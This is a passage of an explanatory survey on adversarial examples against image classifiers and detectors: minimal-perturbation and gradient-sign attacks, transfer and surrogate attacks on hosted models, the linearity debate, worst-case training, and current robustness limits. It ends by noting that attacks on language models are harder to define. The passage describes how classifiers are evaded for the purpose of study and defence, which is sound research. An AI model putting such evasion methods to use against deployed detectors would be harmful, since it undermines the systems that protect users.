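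These limits also make it hard to rank tree ensembles against neural networks. Using a gradient attack on both would make the trees look safer than they are, while using an exact attack on the trees and an approximate one on the network would favour the network.

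## What did this research foresee and miss about deep networks?

Nine years after the first study of spammers who adapt to a filter, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported that deep networks for recognising images change their answer after changes too small to see. For an image x and a chosen wrong class, they looked for the shortest change r that makes the network assign x + r to that class while every pixel stays between 0 and 1. They could not solve this exactly, so they minimised

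c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, wrong class)

and adjusted c until the change only just succeeded. Against AlexNet, a leading object-recognition network of the time, the attack turned randomly chosen photographs into "ostriches". The average change per pixel was 0.0065, less than two of 255 grey levels. They called the altered images adversarial examples, now the usual name for evading inputs.

This is Lowd and Meek's search for the minimal adversarial cost, with L2 distance as the cost. But none of the paper's 13 references is about spam filters or malware detectors.

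### How much was rediscovery?

Biggio and Roli argue that research on deep networks independently rediscovered much of what the security field already knew. They have a stake in this claim, since they co-wrote the 2013 gradient attack on SVMs and neural networks, but the literature supports them on one point, that the newcomers knew little of the older work. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) describes the work of Dalvi and colleagues as a study of attacks that manipulate the learning system, for example through malicious training points. In fact, the spammer in that work changes only the messages.

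The clearest precedent for attacks on deep networks is optimisation against a known model. In 2004, Dalvi and colleagues modelled a spammer who solved an integer program. Biggio and colleagues' 2013 gradient attack took repeated steps and projected the input back into a budget of allowed changes, as later attacks on deep networks do. Their attack looked for the most confident error within that budget, whereas Szegedy and colleagues, also in 2013, looked for the smallest change that causes any error. Biggio and Roli consider seeking confident errors a better test of security, and point to several defences that stopped minimal changes but failed against more confident attacks.

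Surrogate attacks also appeared first in security research, though in a limited form. The 2013 surrogate used the same learning algorithm as the target and was trained on data from the same collection. Researchers later used surrogates to defeat distillation, a training method that had seemed to protect deep networks because it hid their gradients.

Worst-case training has an even closer precedent. Globerson and Roweis minimised a worst-case loss in 2006, and Xu and colleagues connected such losses to weight penalties in 2008. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) cites neither, though the loss it derives for logistic regression is the L∞ case of the dual-norm loss for linear classifiers.

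Security researchers had also learned, partly from a mistake, to test a defence against an attack designed for it. According to Biggio and Roli, Šrndić and Laskov thought in 2013 that an RBF SVM resisted evasion because its nonlinear transformation was too hard to invert. But their attack was suited to linear classifiers, and an attacker can use the gradient to find which features to change without inverting the transformation. Researchers later repeated the mistake with defences for deep networks that hid the gradient from one kind of attack.

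The neural network that the 2013 attack evaded was small, with a single hidden layer. After the attack stalled, Biggio and colleagues wrote that networks seemed "much more robust" than SVMs. Biggio and Roli credit the 2013 paper with the first adversarial examples on handwritten digits against nonlinear algorithms. This is an overstatement, because the paper's digit experiment attacked a linear SVM, and its nonlinear models classified PDFs.

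### Changes that people cannot see

A spammer doesn't mind if the recipient notices some odd words, as long as the advertisement arrives. Security researchers therefore measured how undesirable a change was to the attacker and rarely asked whether anyone could see it.

According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy and colleagues wanted to visualise what networks had learned, and expected that changing an image's class would require visible changes to the object or its background. Goodfellow and colleagues later changed GoogLeNet's classification of an image, using an L∞ perturbation of 0.007, the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. GoogLeNet was another leading network.

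Testing a classifier with random noise does not reveal this weakness. In one test, Szegedy and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 1, the full range of a pixel, to images of digits. The images became hardly readable, but the classifier still labelled 51% of them correctly. Changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06, computed for a particular model, reduced that model's accuracy to zero.

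Another surprise was that such accurate models could be fooled. One could blame a spam filter's failures on its crude features, since word counts ignore what a message means, but that explanation did not fit image networks. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) points out that an attacker can often reduce even a model with better-than-human accuracy to random guessing, and treats robustness as a separate measure of progress. Ordinary object recognition also had no natural adversary comparable to a spammer, so the finding mattered mainly for what it implied about learning. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the networks to a Potemkin village, convincing on natural images but exposed as a fake on inputs that almost never occur naturally.

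### Attacks that work on other models

Szegedy and colleagues also found that an image altered to fool one network often fooled others. They trained two networks of different sizes on one half of a collection of digits and a third network on the other half. When they enlarged the changes computed for the first network to a standard deviation of 0.1, the second network mislabelled 98% of the images and the third mislabelled 43%. With random noise of the same size, each network mislabelled less than 3%.

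In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) extended the test to the older classifiers. They trained a deep network, logistic regression, a linear SVM, a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour classifier on 50,000 digits and attacked each model. They then gave the altered digits to the other models and to an ensemble in which all five voted.

| Model that labels the altered digits | Source of the attack | Share mislabelled |
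|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | Logistic regression | 91.43% |
| Decision tree | Logistic regression | 87.42% |
| Ensemble of all five | Logistic regression | 44.14% |
| Decision tree | Range over the attacks tested | 47.20% to 89.29% |
| Deep network | Range over the attacks tested | 0.82% to 38.27% |

The deep network and the nearest-neighbour classifier were the most resistant to attacks built on other kinds of model. In a separate test, the researchers trained five models of each kind on different sets of 10,000 digits. Attacks transferred between logistic regressions more than 94% of the time and between deep networks at least 49% of the time. Attacks transferred less often between two SVMs, two trees or two nearest-neighbour classifiers.

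"Transferability in Machine Learning" reports attacks on classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, made without knowing how either worked. The attackers used 800 queries to each classifier to train a logistic regression as a surrogate, then crafted adversarial inputs against the surrogate. Amazon's classifier mislabelled 96.19% of these inputs and Google's 88.94%.

These rates come from large changes: the attacks on the deep network, logistic regression and nearest neighbours altered pixels by up to a quarter of their range. People can see such changes but can still read the digits. The changes computed for the tree were less than a tenth as large on average, so its success rate as a source of attacks can't be compared with the others. A model that is rarely fooled by transferred attacks may still be vulnerable to direct ones. With the same limit on pixel changes, Goodfellow and colleagues'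 direct attack made a different deep network mislabel 89.4% of digits.

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, explain when transfer works. Suppose the attacker makes an L2 change of length ε in the direction that raises the surrogate's loss fastest. If the target's loss is roughly linear over that distance, it rises by

ε · S · R,

where S is the length of the target's own gradient and R is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. With ε = 1, S = 3 and R = 0.6, the loss rises by 1.8, compared with 3 for an attacker who knows the target. A large S makes the target easy to attack from any surrogate, and a high R makes a particular surrogate effective.

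In their experiments, attacks also transferred better on average from simple, heavily regularised surrogates, which have smoother losses that vary less from one training set to the next. On images of 8s and 9s, such surrogates worked about as well with a fifth of the data.

### Are deep networks too linear?

Szegedy and colleagues speculated that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets spread densely among ordinary images, as rational numbers are among the reals. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed a simpler cause. Networks consist largely of linear parts because these make them easier to train, and a linear score can change a great deal when many inputs each change slightly.

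For weights w, the worst L∞ change of size ε moves every input by ε in the direction given by the sign of its weight. With n inputs and an average absolute weight of m, the score changes by

ε · m · n.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs. If every weight in a linear model has a magnitude of 0.01, changing each input by 0.007 moves the score by about 10.5 when the signs of the changes match those of the weights. If the signs are random, most of the changes cancel, and the score typically moves by only about 0.03.

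To attack a deep network, Goodfellow and colleagues use the gradient of the loss in place of a linear model's weights. Their fast gradient sign method takes a single step, adding ε times the sign of each gradient entry to the input. With ε = 0.25, it raised the error of a logistic regression trained to tell 3s from 7s, from 1.6% to 99%. If deep networks were highly nonlinear, a single step like this should often fail to change the label. Goodfellow and colleagues also found that the wrong label usually persisted over a wide range of ε, which is evidence against the idea that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets of the input space.

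The same idea might explain why attacks transfer between networks, if networks trained on similar data all resemble the same linear classifier. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a linear softmax classifier and a shallow network of RBF units on digits altered to fool a deep network. When the softmax classifier and the deep network were both wrong, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. For the RBF network and the deep network, the figure was 54.3%.

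Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that the arithmetic leaves out the original score, which can also grow with the number of inputs. They enlarged digit images from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels, about 50 times as many pixels, and trained a linear SVM on each size. Both SVMs had an error rate of 2.7%, and both needed a change of about 0.16 per pixel before they mislabelled 99% of the test digits, so the larger images were no easier to attack.

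As in the earlier comparison of sparse and even weights, extra inputs make an L∞ attack easier when each one carries little information about the class, but not when all are equally informative.

Tanay and Griffin also construct a linear classifier that imperceptible changes can't fool. It is an SVM for images whose left half is random noise and whose right half is entirely black or entirely white. The SVM ignores the left half and weights the right half evenly, so an attacker has to turn the whole right half grey to reach the boundary, which anyone would see. They add that linear models on real digits fail only after visible changes, which look roughly like the average 3 minus the average 7, while the changes that fool deep networks on photographs look like noise.

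Their own explanation is that a boundary can separate the data well and still pass very close to it. Suppose the first feature is +1 or −1, according to the class, and the second always lies between −0.01 and 0.01. If the score is x₁ alone, the input (1, 0) is at a distance of 1 from the boundary. The score x₁ + 50x₂ also labels all the data correctly, but lowering x₂ by just over 0.02 flips the label of that input. This second boundary is tilted along a feature that hardly varies in the data, so the problem doesn't show up on ordinary test inputs.

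A stronger penalty on the weights reduces the tilt. This fits an earlier result from Szegedy and colleagues. As they strengthened the penalty, their linear digit classifiers withstood larger average changes (0.062, 0.10 and then 0.14), but the test error rose from 7.4% to 9.4% and then 20%.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested whether an image and its altered version lie in the same linear region of a network, where the output is an exactly linear function of the input. The two images lay in different regions, and the path between them crossed more regions than a path in a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies the basic assumption of the linear explanation. The result does rule out an exactly linear response, but it is weaker evidence against an approximately linear one, because the slope may change little from one region to the next.

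A model does not have to be linear to be fragile. A tree's score is constant within the region covered by each leaf, yet Demontis and colleagues found that small changes computed for other models fooled random forests on digits by crossing thresholds close to 0 or 1. Nearest-neighbour classifiers fail near mislabelled training examples, which is also unrelated to linearity. Linearity explains why one gradient step is often enough to fool a network, but it does not explain evasion in general.

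### How far apart the classes are

Fawzi and colleagues prove a limit that holds for every linear classifier, however one trains it. If the two classes are equally common and the classifier has no constant term,

average L2 distance to the boundary ≤ ½‖μ₊ − μ₋‖ + 2MR,

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the average inputs of the two classes, M is the greatest length an input can have, and R is the error rate. For a classifier that makes no errors, the average distance is half the gap between the two averages, measured at right angles to the boundary. It cannot exceed half the full gap. An accurate linear classifier is therefore fragile whenever the class averages are close together.

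One example of this uses images that contain either a vertical or a horizontal line. Images with vertical lines are also slightly brighter. Lines occur in every position, so the class averages differ only in brightness. A linear classifier can label every image correctly from the brightness alone. If the images have four pixels, and each pixel is shifted up or down by 0.05 depending on the class, an L2 change of 0.1 is enough to change the linear classifier's label. A quadratic classifier can compare neighbouring pixels and detect the line's direction, so changing its label takes an L2 change of 0.71.

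The results on real images were less encouraging. Fawzi and colleagues scaled all images to length 1 and used a gradient search to estimate the average distance to the boundary.

| Classifier | Digits 4 and 5: error | Distance | Aeroplanes and cars: error | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 7.0% | 0.08 | 21.3% | 0.04 |
| Polynomial SVM, degree 3 | 0.6% | 0.24 | 15% | 0.04 |
| RBF SVM, narrow kernel | 0.5% | 0.32 | 13.1% | 0.06 |

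The search can miss closer evading inputs, especially with a narrow kernel, so the distances it finds are upper limits. On digits, the more flexible classifiers were more accurate and apparently more robust. On photographs, the extra flexibility hardly helped, although photographs were on average 0.39 from the nearest photograph of the other class. In this sample, at least, the classes were much further apart than the distance the attacks needed to move an image.

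Fawzi and colleagues also prove that a linear classifier is more robust to random noise than to a worst-case change, by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of input dimensions. For the linear SVM on digits, the measured distances were 0.97 for noise and 0.08 for an attack.

They blame classifiers that are too inflexible for the task, and so agree with Goodfellow and colleagues that more nonlinearity could help. However, their theorems do not cover deep networks, and their experiments give little reason to expect depth to solve the problem. Adding a second layer to a small convolutional network made it more robust, but adding a third had only a marginal effect. Perturbations with a norm of about 0.3% of the image's norm changed the predictions of two very deep networks, VGG-16 and VGG-19.

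### Which tools carried over

Worst-case training carried over best to deep networks, with an attack at each training step replacing the formula used for linear classifiers. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network this way with their one-step attack, which reduced its error under the same attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. The trained network's average confidence in its remaining errors was 81.4%. Because the test used the same kind of attack as the training, a stronger attack could have caused more errors.

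A weight penalty worked much less well than worst-case training. Goodfellow and colleagues successfully trained a network on attacks with ε = 0.25, but an L1 penalty on the first layer with a coefficient of only 0.0025 left it with more than 5% training error. In a deep network, the penalty overstates the damage an attacker can do, because a single change to the input cannot be the worst one for every unit at once.

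Simple bounds on the score become too loose for a similar reason. Szegedy and colleagues calculated how much each layer of AlexNet could magnify a change, and their limits for the eight main layers ranged from 2.75 to 11. Their product allows a magnification of about 790,000. A small product would prove the network stable, but one this large gives almost no information about its stability on real images.

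Exact verification also works for deep networks in principle. A mixed-integer program can represent a unit that computes max(0, z) with one yes-or-no variable, which the solver can drop if z has the same sign for every perturbation within the budget. AlexNet's two fully connected hidden layers have 8,192 such units, and its convolutional layers add many more. In the worst case, the search grows exponentially with the number of units that still need a variable. Exact programs ran for an hour without finishing even on some tree ensembles for small images of digits, so large image networks usually need looser bounds.

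Biggio and colleagues had recommended defending malware detectors by enclosing the known data tightly. Biggio and Roli describe a test of this defence on the vision system of iCub, a humanoid robot, in which a deep network turned images into features and an SVM used them to recognise 28 objects. Rejecting inputs whose features lay far from the training data stopped only small changes to the images. Larger changes gave an image almost the same features as a genuine example of another class, although it still looked nothing like one. A classifier cannot separate inputs that its features do not distinguish, so the network that produces the features has to change.

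The early query methods and games have also been hard to extend. Lowd and Meek's method relies on a linear boundary and Nelson and colleagues' method relies on a convex region, but a deep network may have neither. Biggio and Roli think the games need too much computation for large datasets with many features, and doubt that real attackers have the objectives these games assume.

### How robust deep networks are now

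Defending deep networks against small changes to images remains an unsolved problem. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) used CIFAR-10, the set of small colour photographs on which researchers most often test such defences. It improved the best accuracy under a standard set of attacks by 3 percentage points, but projected that existing methods would not solve the problem even with unlimited computing power. People labelled about 90% of the attacked images correctly. Most of the other 10% had changed so much that the original label no longer fitted, so part of the networks' remaining error comes from the test.

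Researchers are also still studying the cause. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) includes "some attempts to explain the phenomenon" in its description of a decade of work on the subject.

*Position* (2025), a critique of research on attacks against language models, says progress has been slow even on "toy" problems such as small perturbations, often because of weak evaluations. It argues that attacks on language models are even harder to define, prevent and measure. A spam filter's designer can say exactly when an attack has succeeded because the filter makes only one kind of decision, whereas a general-purpose language model has no such single task.
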